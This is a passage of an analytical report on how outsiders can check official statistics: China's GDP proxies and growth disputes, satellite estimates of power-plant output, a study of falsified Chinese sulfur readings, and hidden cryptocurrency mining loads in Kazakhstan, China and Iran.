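rail freight: 0.035 / 0.463 = 8 percent

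bank loans: 0.275 / 0.463 = 59 percent

With these weights, the 2026 example becomes:

0.33 × 3.9 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.59 × 6 = 5.0 percent

If loans had grown by 8 percent instead of 6, the equal-weight index would rise from 4.0 to 4.6 and this one from 5.0 to 6.2.

Because lamps run on electricity, Clark and colleagues also made two corrections for the direct link between electricity and light. The milder one assumes that electricity responds to true output at least as strongly as loans do, which reduces electricity's measured link with light by a factor of 1.3. The harsher one treats the whole link as spurious. Both shift weight from electricity to loans, but the harsher one makes electricity's weight negative, so it is better read as an outer limit than a realistic estimate.

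To turn the weighted index into GDP growth, the economists fitted a line between the index and official national growth for 2005 to 2012, then used that line for later years. For the last quarter of 2015, when official growth was 6.6 percent in log points, they obtained:

| Indicators | Predicted growth (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li Keqiang index with equal weights | 6.3 | |
| The three indicators with weights from lights | 8.2 | 7.1–9.2 |
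| The same, with provincial GDP as a fourth indicator | 7.2 | 6.7–9.2 |
| Four indicators, milder electricity correction | 8.0 | 6.4–10.5 |
| Four indicators, harsher electricity correction | 10.6 | 7.5–10.9 |
| Indicators from a Barclays index, without loans | 4.3 | 3.8–7.9 |
| All available indicators and price indexes | 8.6 | 7.0–10.6 |

Clark and colleagues concluded that growth had not slowed sharply and that official figures might even understate it, perhaps because the bureau was missing part of the expanding service sector.

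This conclusion is weaker than the method behind the weights. The line is fitted to official growth for 2005 to 2012, so any exaggeration in those years carries over into the prediction. One private index in the study, from Lombard Street Research, put growth in late 2015 at 2.9 percent by its own method. After the economists fitted it to official GDP in the same way, it gave 6.8 percent. The procedure can show whether growth slowed more than the government reported, but not whether official growth was too high on average.

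The result also depends heavily on loans. The weights are right only if an extra yuan of lending meant as much for output in 2015 as it had over the previous decade, which is doubtful if banks were lending more to keep weak companies and local governments afloat. Clark and colleagues reply that estimates are also high without loans, but this is true only when price indexes are added. Adding two price indexes to the Barclays indicators raises the estimate from 4.3 percent to about 8.8 percent, so the method cannot settle an argument over one or two percentage points. Chen and colleagues also used lights, electricity and freight, but they replaced loans with taxes and trade and took the years before 2008 as their standard. They found that growth was overstated.

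### The dispute over growth since 2020

China reported growth of 3 percent in 2022 and about 5 percent a year after that, despite a collapse in the property market. Researchers outside the statistics bureau disagree about whether growth that high was possible.

The San Francisco Fed's China Cyclical Activity Tracker, or China CAT, is in some ways a broader Li Keqiang index. It combines electricity production, rail freight, exports, retail sales, industrial production, investment, new floor space and consumer sentiment. The tracker removes the slow-moving trend from each series, puts them all on the same scale and extracts their common movement. The San Francisco Fed checks the result against other countries' reported exports to China and Hong Kong, which Chinese statisticians do not control, though trade disputes have made that check less reliable since about 2018. For the four quarters to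 the end of 2025, the tracker was 0.486 standard deviations below trend, which means somewhat weaker growth than usual. Because the trend has been removed, the tracker gives no growth rate to compare with the official 5 percent.

Among the American central bankers, Federal Reserve Board economists Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025) reached the verdict most favorable to the official figures. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* also extracts a common movement from many indicators. In their estimate, growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while official growth declined smoothly. (The loan-heavy index of Clark and colleagues stays nearly flat in those years.) Since early 2020 their estimate and official growth have moved closely together, and in late 2024 both were around 5 percent. Barcelona and colleagues conclude that recent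 growth does not appear overstated. But they assume that the long-run trend in official GDP is correct and use the indicators only to estimate the ups and downs around it.

*Gauging the Strength of China's Economy in Uncertain Times* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, argues that true growth was moderately below the official average of 4.5 percent over three years, but far above the stagnation that some commentators described. Hunter Clark, who co-wrote the post, also co-wrote the 2017 paper suggesting that growth was understated. He still considers credit a good guide, but now watches the change in the flow of new credit relative to GDP, which was slightly negative in late 2024. The post sets its estimate equal to official growth in 2021, so it too cannot detect any exaggeration already present that year.

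*The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025), by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, gives much lower numbers. It puts growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 percent and says the economy probably shrank in 2022. Rhodium's analysts argue that nothing has replaced property as a source of growth, that consumption is weak and prices are falling, and that the government cut interest rates and approved emergency spending as if it faced a crisis. The evidence from policy is ambiguous, though, because a government determined to reach 5 percent growth might spend just as freely if growth had slipped to 4 percent. The analysts do not think the leadership keeps a secret set of accurate accounts. They believe that high reported growth helps China attract investment and bargain with other governments, and that officials may not know how far the figures are from the truth.

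In *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai, the economist Mark Kruger tried to avoid official indicators altogether. He used 102 countries' records of imports from China, 94 countries' records of exports to China, and a private survey of service companies. These implied growth of 5.7 percent a year from early 2024 to mid-2025, compared with 5.1 percent in the official figures. But Kruger used official GDP for 2012 to 2023 to estimate the relationship between these indicators and GDP growth, so his proxy has exactly the same average growth as the official series in those years. It also relies on trade at a time when exports were the strongest part of the economy.

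Much of the disagreement comes from how these researchers use official GDP. Those who take its trend, starting point or average as given estimate growth near 5 percent, or moderately below it. Rhodium's analysts do not accept official GDP, and their estimate is near half of that. The disagreement cannot be settled with the indicators alone, because converting them into a growth rate requires knowing how they relate to GDP, and official GDP is the only long series available.

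The treatment of property accounts for another part. According to the New York Fed post, property had contributed about a quarter of GDP, and after 2021 sales fell by 60 percent while the floor area under construction fell by only 20 percent. If the sector's output followed floor area, its decline reduced GDP by about 0.25 × 20 = 5 percent, or 1.7 points a year over three years. If output followed sales, the reduction was 15 percent, or 5 points a year. The actual loss was probably in between, since builders kept working on homes they had already sold but started few new ones. Depending on where the loss fell in that range, strong exports and factory investment could have offset most of it or only a small part.

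### GDP and electricity in 2026

China's GDP grew 4.6 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). The government's target for the year is 4.5 to 5.0 percent, its lowest in decades, as AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* notes. Some figures in the same release are hard to reconcile with that growth. The Chinese text, in 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026), reports that investment fell 7.2 percent, property investment fell 20.6 percent and retail sales of consumer goods rose only 1.1 percent. Exports rose 16.4 percent but imports rose 22.3 percent, so the trade surplus in goods grew by only about 0.2 trillion yuan, while GDP grew by 5.7 trillion.

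The investment figure includes land and secondhand equipment, which are not part of GDP. It also comes from the project reports that Chen and colleagues found so inflated, so some of the fall may be a correction of past exaggeration. A global energy shock has probably made imports more expensive, so the surplus may have grown faster in real terms than in nominal terms.

Electricity use rose 3.9 percent, which is 0.7 points less than GDP. By Li's method of 2007 that would be a mild warning, but the economy has changed. Services were about 42 percent of GDP when he spoke, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, and they are now 59 percent. As premier, Li himself said that electricity, freight and loans had become less relevant. In September 2026 services used only 21 percent of China's electricity, while industry and construction used 64 percent and households 13 percent.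 Suppose electricity use in each sector had grown as fast as the sector's official output (5.2 percent for services, 3.8 percent for industry and construction, 3.7 percent for farming), and household use as fast as real incomes (4.4 percent). With September's shares, total use would have risen by:

0.206 × 5.2 + 0.645 × 3.8 + 0.015 × 3.7 + 0.134 × 4.4 = 4.2 percent

The shift toward services therefore explains more than half of the gap, and slightly better efficiency would explain the rest. So the official figures are consistent with one another, but they could also be consistent if officials had inflated output in every sector by a similar amount.

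New uses of electricity have the opposite effect. When a driver replaces a gasoline car with an electric one, electricity use rises even if the economy does not grow. Charging stations used 57 percent more electricity in September than a year earlier, and internet data services used 35.4 percent more. Together they accounted for about 8.7 terawatt-hours of the national increase of about 10.7. All other users combined used roughly 0.2 percent more, while official industrial output rose 5.5 percent.

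One month is weak evidence, because a cool September can reduce air conditioning enough to hide considerable growth. Weather affects factories less, but industry and construction together used only 1.7 percent more electricity. Falling construction and a shift from steel and cement to robots and batteries could account for that, but so could overstated industrial output. An outsider would need several years of data on electricity use and physical output for each branch of industry to tell which. The national totals could still reveal a collapse like the one in early 2009, but they cannot show whether China's economy is growing at 3 percent or 4.6 percent.

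## Watching power stations from space

Analysts can use satellites to check the electricity figures themselves, because power stations that burn fuel give off vapor, heat and gases that foreign instruments can record. The nitrogen dioxide check on China's coal statistics covered a whole region, but newer methods estimate the output of single plants.

### What a running plant gives off

Water vapor is the easiest sign of a running plant to photograph. Many large plants cool their steam in wide, curved concrete towers, where evaporating water produces a white plume while the plant runs. If the plant has a wet scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust and saturates the exhaust with water, a second plume rises from the chimney. Smoke is a less reliable sign because the exhaust of an efficient, well-filtered plant is almost invisible.

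Heat is another sign, but the thermal images from the US satellite Landsat 8 have a resolution of only 100 meters, and the satellite passes over a given plant only once every 16 days.

Satellites can also measure the gases that power stations emit. Carbon dioxide is the most direct evidence of burning, but oceans, soils and forests also emit and absorb it, which hides the emissions of all but the largest plants. The instruments cover narrow strips of ground and need clear skies. One research group obtained only 20 usable readings of 14 plants between 2014 and 2018. *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (2025) addresses this shortage by training a neural network on both simulated and real plumes. Nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide are easier to trace to a source, but the amount a plant emits per unit of electricity depends on its fuel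 and filters.

### From image to output

Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions worldwide, relies on water vapor plumes from power stations. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (Couture, Alvara and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which coalition members WattTime and TransitionZero developed.

The researchers first compiled an inventory of the world's fuel-burning plants, listing each plant's location, fuel, cooling system and capacity (its maximum output). They marked the cooling towers and scrubber chimneys on a map, then collected images from three sources. The company Planet Labs photographs most places daily at a resolution of 3 meters, Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass every five days at 10 meters, and Landsat 8 provides ordinary images at 30 meters. The team discarded images that were too cloudy. It also discarded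 chimney images taken in hot or dry weather, including all those taken at 32°C or above, because vapor does not condense into a visible plume in those conditions.

Software then cuts out the area around each tower or chimney. Two types of model estimate whether the plant is running and its capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that it is producing. One uses brightness statistics, some of them calculated after subtracting a typical image of the same spot so that a white roof is not mistaken for a plume. The other is a neural network. The team trained both types on plants in the United States, Europe and Australia that report their output at least hourly. Another model combines the irregular snapshots into an average capacity factor for the preceding 30 days, and the 30-day averages give an annual one.

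Where a plant has both kinds of plume, the tower estimate counts twice as much as the chimney estimate, because it is more reliable. At Bełchatów in Poland, Europe's largest power plant, the tower model performed more than twice as well, according to Climate TRACE. Suppose that a plant with a capacity of 1 GW has an annual capacity factor of 0.60 according to the tower model and 0.48 according to the chimney model:

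capacity factor = (2 × 0.60 + 0.48) / 3 = 0.56

annual output = 0.56 × 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 4,906 GWh, or about 4.9 TWh

Climate TRACE multiplies a plant's estimated electricity output by the carbon dioxide that such a plant emits per unit of electricity. This step uses data that governments supply to the International Energy Agency, so the electricity estimate is more independent of official statistics than the emissions estimate. The electricity estimate still depends on the inventory listing the right capacity. If the inventory lists a 1.2 GW plant as 1 GW, the estimated output will be a sixth too low however good the images are. A plant missing from the inventory has no estimate.

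### Accuracy at single plants

For a single image from Planet Labs or Sentinel-2, the tower models' typical (root-mean-square) error in the capacity factor was 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.34 for always guessing the average. Over 30 days the error fell to 0.15 for plants like those in the training data and 0.20 for others. If the errors had been independent, averaging roughly ten usable images per plant per month would have reduced the error to about 0.20/√10 = 0.06. Much of the error at a plant therefore seems to recur from one image to the next, and more frequent images would not remove it.

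The table shows the errors in annual output for 2019 to 2022. Couture and her co-authors tested the models on plants not used to fit them, but the "training group" rows cover plants that met the strict standards for training. The alternative in the fourth column assumes that every plant in a country runs at the national average rate for its fuel.

| Plants | Number | Typical error, plumes (TWh) | Typical error, national average (TWh) | Average error, plumes (TWh) |
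|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, training group | 78 | 1.68 | 2.99 | +0.06 |
| United States, others | 6 | 2.92 | 3.90 | −0.66 |
| Europe, training group | 59 | 1.38 | 2.43 | +0.35 |
| Europe, others | 27 | 1.39 | 1.27 | −0.55 |
| Australia, training group | 7 | 2.05 | 2.19 | −1.46 |
| India | 50 | 2.12 | 2.58 | −1.38 |
| Türkiye | 8 | 2.08 | 2.80 | −0.94 |

Across all 236 plants, the typical error was 1.75 TWh, about a third of the output of the 1 GW plant in the example. The models are most accurate in the United States and in the European training group. Elsewhere they usually underestimate output, partly because they seldom predict very high capacity factors. The American and European plants used to train the chimney models averaged 40 to 50 percent of capacity. Three Turkish plants ran at about 80 percent, and the chimney models underestimated their capacity factors by 30 to 41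 percentage points.

These results apply mainly to coal. Plants in the training group had to have at least half their capacity in coal, and Couture and colleagues say in the journal version that most of the other test plants also burned mainly coal. They give no separate error for gas or oil. A larger gap is that the tests include no Chinese plants, although the models produce estimates for them. Anyone using those estimates has to assume that the errors resemble those in India or Europe.

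The tests may also slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers removed a couple of hundred images that showed a plume although the plant had reported no output, because they suspected a delay between the report and the photograph or a mistake in the report. That was sensible for training, but it also removed some apparent failures. Such a mismatch could be a useful warning in a country where reports are less trustworthy.

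### How plant errors add up

An error of a third at one plant may hardly matter in a national total, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If n plants each have a typical error σ, and the errors of any two plants have correlation ρ, then:

typical error in the total = σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Take a country with 400 plants that each produce 5 TWh a year, or 2,000 TWh in all, and let σ be 1.75 TWh:

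| Correlation between plants' errors | Typical error in the total (TWh) | Share of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 35 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 78 | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 224 | 11% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 700 | 35% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors for different plants makes the error in the total more than six times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in a comparison of a few plants. Hot weather or an unfamiliar pattern of operation could easily cause it by affecting many plants in a country at once.

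The estimates for India were too low by an average of 1.38 TWh per plant, which made the total for the 50 plants 50 × 1.38 = 69 TWh a year too low. The remaining scatter is √(2.12² − 1.38²) = 1.61 TWh per plant. If it is independent from plant to plant, it adds only 1.61 × √50 = 11 TWh to the error in the total, about a sixth of the 69 TWh from the shared error. If the average plant produced 8 TWh, the total was about 17 percent too low.

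Errors at individual plants cancelled out better in the United States. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compares the coalition's estimates with Vulcan, a database built mainly from chimney monitors and fuel records. For the 65 plants in the comparison with plume-based estimates in 2019, the differences had a standard deviation of 46.4 percent, and only 28 plants agreed to within 20 percent. Yet total emissions differed by only 5.8 percent. That is the difference independent errors of this size would typically leave across 65 equally large plants (46.4/√65 = 5.8), so there is little sign of a shared error. But this was an easy test, since most of the American plants suited to the method were also in its training group.

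The other 1,726 plants had no usable plume, so Climate TRACE assumed that each ran at the national average rate for its fuel. The estimates for these plants were on average 50 percent too low. Small plants with large percentage errors account for much of that gap, but the total was still 14 percent too low. Using such estimates to check a government is also largely circular. The average rate for a fuel is normally the country's reported generation divided by its capacity, so adding up the plants mostly reproduces the government's own figure.

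### Chinese sulfur readings against a satellite

Tests of plume models mostly assume that plants report honestly. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) used satellite data to check plants' reports. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese firms had to publish hourly readings from monitors in their chimneys. On 1 July 2014, the limit on sulfur dioxide for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter of exhaust. In "key regions", the most polluted and populous areas, it fell to 50.

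The economists collected readings from 256 coal plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai from November 2013 to July 2016. They compared these with sulfur dioxide data from OMI, a NASA satellite instrument, averaged over the area within 35 kilometers of each plant. Most Chinese plants are in crowded industrial areas, so they kept only the 35 plants that had at least half of the generating capacity within that radius. They used a regression to estimate the change at the deadline, adjusting for the season and for differences between plants and years. For the satellite data, they also adjusted for weather and missing readings.

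The paper gives the changes in log points, which convert to these percentages:

| Isolated plants | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | −31% | −17% |
| Outside key regions | −28% | −19% |
| In key regions | −40% | 0% |

Satellite readings should fall less than the plants' own readings, because the satellite also picks up sulfur dioxide from other sources nearby. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, both measures fell by about 24 percent outside the key regions. That agreement suggests the satellite can detect a real reduction. In the key regions, where the limit was hardest to meet, the plants reported the largest fall and the satellite detected none.

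Falsified readings would explain this, and the penalties for falsifying data had been lower than those for breaking the limit. Plants in key regions also tended to report much better compliance after a gap in their data. These gaps lasted 19 days on average. Managers may instead have shifted production to dirtier units without monitors. The economists found no increase in emissions at nearby factories that could have hidden a real improvement, though they relied on the factories' own monitors for this. Leaving out the winter heating months did not change the result.

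The evidence from the key regions is limited, however, because it comes from only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, or about seven plants. If the satellite had recorded the same share of the reported fall there as it did elsewhere, its readings would have dropped by about 28 percent. Even if that share is exactly right, such a drop is a little under two standard errors from no change. Not all the plants pretended to comply, either, since their own readings met the new limit only about half the time just after the deadline.

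The study tested pollution reports, not electricity reports. A plant that installs a better scrubber can halve its sulfur dioxide while generating as much electricity as before, so a fall in the gas does not show a fall in output. Scrubbers can also cause errors in the plume method. If a manager switches one off to save money, the chimney plume disappears and the model may classify a running plant as idle. Using both signals would help, because a vanished plume together with rising sulfur dioxide points to a disabled scrubber.

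### Plants and hours that the images miss

Hydroelectric, wind and solar plants have no exhaust. Nuclear plants may have cooling towers, but Climate TRACE's models cover only plants that burn fuel. Many gas plants have neither a wet tower nor a scrubber, and some coal plants in dry regions use air cooling. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025), the latest account of the coalition's methods, reports that only 4 percent of plants have a suitable plume. These plants are mostly large and emit about 43 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil-fuel power generation. Their share of all electricity is smaller, because the total also includes sources that burn nothing.

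The three kinds of satellite pass over at around 11 a.m. on average, so the models have to infer a plant's night-time output from how it runs in the morning. This could become a serious problem in China. Carbon Brief's *Record solar growth keeps China's CO2 falling in first half of 2025* (2025) describes record growth in solar power and falling coal-fired generation, even as companies build more coal plants. If coal plants cut output when the sun is high and raise it in the evening, late-morning images will show them when their output is lowest. The estimates would then fall faster than actual output, and the same error would affect plants across the country.

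Measuring pollutant gases from space may help estimate the output of gas-fired plants. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measures emissions from the power plant at Colossus 2, the AI data center in Tennessee. It uses TEMPO, an instrument that stays above North America and measures nitrogen dioxide hourly in daylight. The researchers rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged two weeks of them to bring out the plume. Multiplying the amount of gas in a slice across the plume by the wind speed gives the plant's emission rate. They calibrated the method against chimney monitors at seven other American plants. Converting emissions to electricity requires knowing how much nitrogen oxide the turbines release per unit of output. Similar work in China would need a different satellite.

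### Testing a national total

Climate TRACE now updates its estimates monthly, with a lag of about two months. Lancellotti and colleagues put the average error at 1.25 million tons of carbon dioxide a year per plant, for plants that emit between 0 and 35 million tons. This figure cannot be compared directly with the typical error of 2.04 million tons in the 2024 study, because it covers thousands of plants, many of them small. In an outside check, *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant CO2 emissions*, Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2026) found that agreement with Vulcan had improved in some respects and worsened in others, and they still advise caution.

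Small changes in the estimated totals are therefore unreliable. Climate TRACE (2026) reported that emissions from the world's power sector fell by 0.13 percent in 2025, or about 20 million tons. The 2024 study applied the plume models to 1,042 plants, with a typical error of 2.04 million tons per plant. Even if those errors were independent, the total for these plants alone would typically be off by 2.04 × √1,042 = 66 million tons. Errors that stay the same from year to year would cancel in a comparison between years, but the effect of a growing midday dip in coal power would not.

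Suppose that plants with visible plumes generate 40 percent of a country's electricity. If the estimate for those plants is off by 6 percent, as in the American comparison, the error is 2.4 percent of the national total. If it is off by 17 percent, as it may have been in India, the error is nearly 7 percent. The other 60 percent has no independent estimate, so a government could change its figures for hydropower or gas without creating a mismatch with the plumes.

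The models usually underestimate output outside the regions they were trained on, so an estimate 15 percent below the official figure is weak evidence that a government has exaggerated. An estimate 15 percent above it would be much more suspicious, because it could mean the government is hiding generation. Plume estimates could expose very large falsifications of coal-fired output, but they are too coarse to show whether a country's electricity use grew by 2 or 4 percent in a year.

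## Unregistered cryptocurrency mining: computing that did and did not show in the figures

Official electricity figures might reveal smaller changes than satellite images can, if the government reports them honestly. Cryptocurrency mining is the closest real test of whether such figures can reveal hidden computing. Like an AI data center, a mine consists of computers that run day and night, and electricity is its main operating cost. Miners in several countries have also operated without permits or despite a ban, while the authorities tried to estimate how much power they were using.

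Most of these miners produce Bitcoin. Their computers guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the miner who finds it adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how fast the network solves puzzles of a known difficulty, but it is harder to tell which countries the computers are in. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research center, gets location data from a few mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power and share the rewards.

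A hashrate converts to electricity as follows:

power = hashrate × energy per guess

*Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) estimates that the mining machines running in 2021 used an average of 63.6 joules per trillion guesses. At that efficiency, one exahash per second (EH/s), or a million trillion guesses per second, takes 63.6 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling. This gives a rough check on governments' claims about mining.

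### Kazakhstan's extra 8 percent

Kazakhstan has cheap coal-fired electricity and borders China, and many miners moved there when China began to restrict mining in 2021. Kazakhstan's electricity use had normally grown by 1 to 2 percent a year. On 5 November 2021, the vice minister of energy, Murat Zhurebekov, said that it had grown by about 8 percent, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW, over the previous ten months. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*, he said the ministry "associated" the increase with miners, mainly unregistered ones. Only 50 mining centers were operating legally.

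The ministry seems to have reached this figure by elimination rather than by metering mines. If an 8 percent increase was 1,000 to 1,200 MW, the country's average load before it was 12.5 to 15 GW. Zhurebekov attributed the whole increase to mining and none of it to ordinary growth. If ordinary growth had continued at 1 to 2 percent, mining would explain only 750 to 1,050 MW. Recovery from the pandemic may also have added some demand. The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan's Power Shortages* (2021) lists the 8 percent growth and the unregistered miners as separate causes of the shortage.

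The Kazakh energy news site QazaqGreen (2021) reported that by late December the ministry had changed its account, putting all mining at about 1,000 MW and the unregistered share at about half. Unregistered mining would then have been about 500 MW, or 3 to 4 percent of the national load.

The growth figure also shrank, from 8 percent for the first ten months of 2021 to 6.1 percent for the whole year, according to a government statement of February 2022 on the website of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2022). The two figures are hard to reconcile, because consumption in November and December would have had to be 2 or 3 percent lower than a year earlier. The swing from 8 percent growth to that decline would be about as large as the entire mining load, but most of the mines were still running in January. The 8 percent was probably a preliminary figure or covered only the months of fastest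 growth. The statement put average growth in earlier years at 2 percent, so with 6.1 percent the excess in 2021 is about 4 percent, or 500 to 600 MW on average over the year. That is still a clear break from the past, and in the southern part of the grid consumption grew by 12 percent.

Data from outside Kazakhstan support the ministry's explanation better than its own arithmetic does. The country's share of the world's hashrate was 6.17 percent in January 2021, which works out at about 9.2 EH/s. It peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). So the additional load was:

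(27.3 − 9.2) × 63.6 MW = 1,150 MW

This estimate agrees closely with the vice minister's range, and the pools that supplied the data had no stake in Kazakhstan's energy policy. But the agreement is partly luck, because the Cambridge center's earlier assumption about the machines' efficiency would give 1,340 MW. In addition, some miners who appeared to be in Kazakhstan may have been in China, connecting through Kazakh servers. Even so, mining very likely caused most of the unusual growth.

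It is less clear that mining caused the blackouts. The grid operator, KEGOC, cancelled all planned supplies to miners from 24 to 31 January 2022 (QazaqGreen, 2022). On 25 January southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan lost power for about twelve hours. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* treats this as the culmination of months of excessive demand. But registered miners should have been off the grid by then, so only unregistered ones could have been adding to the load. In its statement, the government also blamed the shortages on more frequent breakdowns at power stations.

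### China's return from zero

According to Cambridge data reported by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from above 65 percent in April 2020 to 46 percent by April 2021. The government banned mining in June 2021. The pools reported no hashrate from China in July and August, then 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29 percent of the world total. China's share was 21.11 percent in January 2022.

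Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge center thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, and at first hid their location by routing their connections through foreign servers. The zero was thus an error in the check, caused by the ban whose effect it was supposed to measure. After the initial alarm passed, Chinese miners apparently went back to servers inside China, which are faster and therefore more profitable. Similar disguises probably explain why Germany and Ireland appear in the data with 3.06 and 1.97 percent, although the center knows of no significant mining in either.

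Much of the shutdown was real, though. The worldwide hashrate, which miners can't disguise, fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and didn't return to about its pre-ban level until December.

Neumueller puts Bitcoin's worldwide electricity use at 95.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022. If China's share of electricity was the same as its share of hashrate in January:

0.2111 × 95.5 = 20.2 TWh a year

20.2 TWh / 8,760 hours = 2.3 GW

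China used roughly 8,300 TWh of electricity in 2021, so the hidden mines accounted for about 0.24 percent. They used about 1.7 TWh a month, while national consumption in September 2026 was about 10.7 TWh higher than a year earlier. A slightly cooler month could hide a load as small as the mines'.

The 2.3 GW figure is uncertain because nobody knows exactly which machines miners use. For January 2024, the Cambridge index gave a best estimate of 19.0 GW for the whole network, with theoretical limits of 9.1 and 44.0 GW. Applying the same proportions to China's mines gives a range of 1.1 to 5.3 GW. Even the upper limit is less than 0.6 percent of national consumption. Before the ban, a 46 percent share of Bitcoin's 2021 electricity use would have been about 4.7 GW, or 0.5 percent of national consumption, so the national total would barely have changed even if every machine had stopped.

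Miners also made themselves hard to find locally by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid, according to the Cambridge center. A mine with its own unreported hydropower station would not create a gap between reported electricity generation and reported use.

China still had 14 percent of the world's hashrate in October 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025), which attributes the revival in mining to cheap electricity and a boom in data center building in some provinces. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts the share at 12.2 percent in mid-2026, or about 115 EH/s. Newer machines use far less energy per guess. Preliminary Cambridge figures in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* put the network's electricity use at about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, when its hashrate was about 1,066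 EH/s. At that efficiency, 115 EH/s takes 20.5 TWh a year, or again about 2.3 GW. Five years after the ban, mining in China still uses about as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce, and outsiders know of it mainly because miners leave traces on the internet.

### Iran's shifting estimates

Iran allows licensed mining, but subsidized electricity makes unlicensed mining very profitable. In May 2021, 50 licensed centers used 209 MW, while 85 percent of mining was unlicensed, according to a story in Fortune (2021). If that percentage applies to electricity, all mining used 209 / 0.15 = 1,390 MW. Officials have since given many other figures:

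| Date | Official estimate | Mining load (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | All mining | 2,000 |
| February 2025 | Illegal devices still running | about 2,400 |
| May 2025 | Illegal mining | more than 4,000 |
| July 2025 | Mining | about 2,000 |
| Undated | 427,000 active devices | more than 1,400 |

The first figure comes from *Tavanir Company* (2021) by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, and the fourth from a later report by the same broadcaster. Tavanir is the state electricity company. The February figure follows from bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025), which reports that Tavanir had seized devices using about 800 MW and thought three times as many were still running. The other two figures come from Shafaq News' *Crypto mining strains Iran's power grid, threatens summer blackouts* (2025)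 and the Iranian news agency WANA.

The estimate halved between May and July 2025, though there is no sign that half the miners had left. In July Tavanir said that 2,000 MW was about 5 percent of consumption, which implies an average national load of about 40 GW. The estimates in the table therefore range from 3.5 to 10 percent of the load. A load that large ought to affect national totals, unlike the load from China's mines.

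Officials said that grid demand fell by 2,400 MW during an internet outage in 2025 because 900,000 illegal mining devices lost their connection. The outage is a useful test because a mining machine earns nothing offline, while most other appliances keep working. The drop works out to about 2.7 kilowatts per device, which is plausible. But whatever caused the outage may also have closed offices and workshops, and the officials' estimate does not account for that.

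Hashrate data point to a far smaller load. The Cambridge center put Iran at 3.75 EH/s in August 2021. At 63.6 MW per EH/s, that is about 240 MW, an eighth of the official estimate a month later. The analytics company Elliptic thought Iran's share of world mining was over a percentage point higher than the 3.4 percent in Cambridge's data for early 2020, but even 4.5 percent of Bitcoin's electricity use in 2021 would be only about 460 MW. Philpot's figures give Iran about 7 EH/s in mid-2025. To use 2,000 MW at that hashrate, Iranian machines would have needed more than four times as much energy per guess as the world average in 2021.

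Iranian miners hide their location. Masih Alavi, the head of a licensed mining company, said in a news story reposted by Naharnet (2024) that private networks that mask location make the load hard to measure. Location data must therefore miss some miners. But officials also have a reason to exaggerate the load, because illegal mining is a convenient explanation for blackouts in a country whose power stations run short of gas. The true figure is probably between the two sets of estimates, but neither set is good enough to narrow it further.

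Inspectors found individual sites mostly by means other than consumption statistics. The state used spies to look for machines in homes and mosques, and Tavanir offered rewards of $725 for reports of unlicensed farms. Complaints from neighbors about voltage drops led to the discovery of one site, and power company staff once stopped a vehicle carrying 26 machines. Miners responded by spreading their equipment over several rented apartments. In Tehran Province, inspectors found 104 farms with 1,465 devices, an average of 14 devices and 32 kilowatts per farm. Together the farms used only 3.36 MW, about 0.2 percent of the national mining load that the same official gave.

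Even a perfect record of metered consumption would not have identified these sites reliably. Illegal mining sites use household, agricultural or factory connections, and some bypass the meter (Ynetnews, *The black market drain*). Metered electricity appears in the statistics under the wrong type of customer. Unmetered electricity still appears in the power stations' output, but the utility has to count it as a loss.

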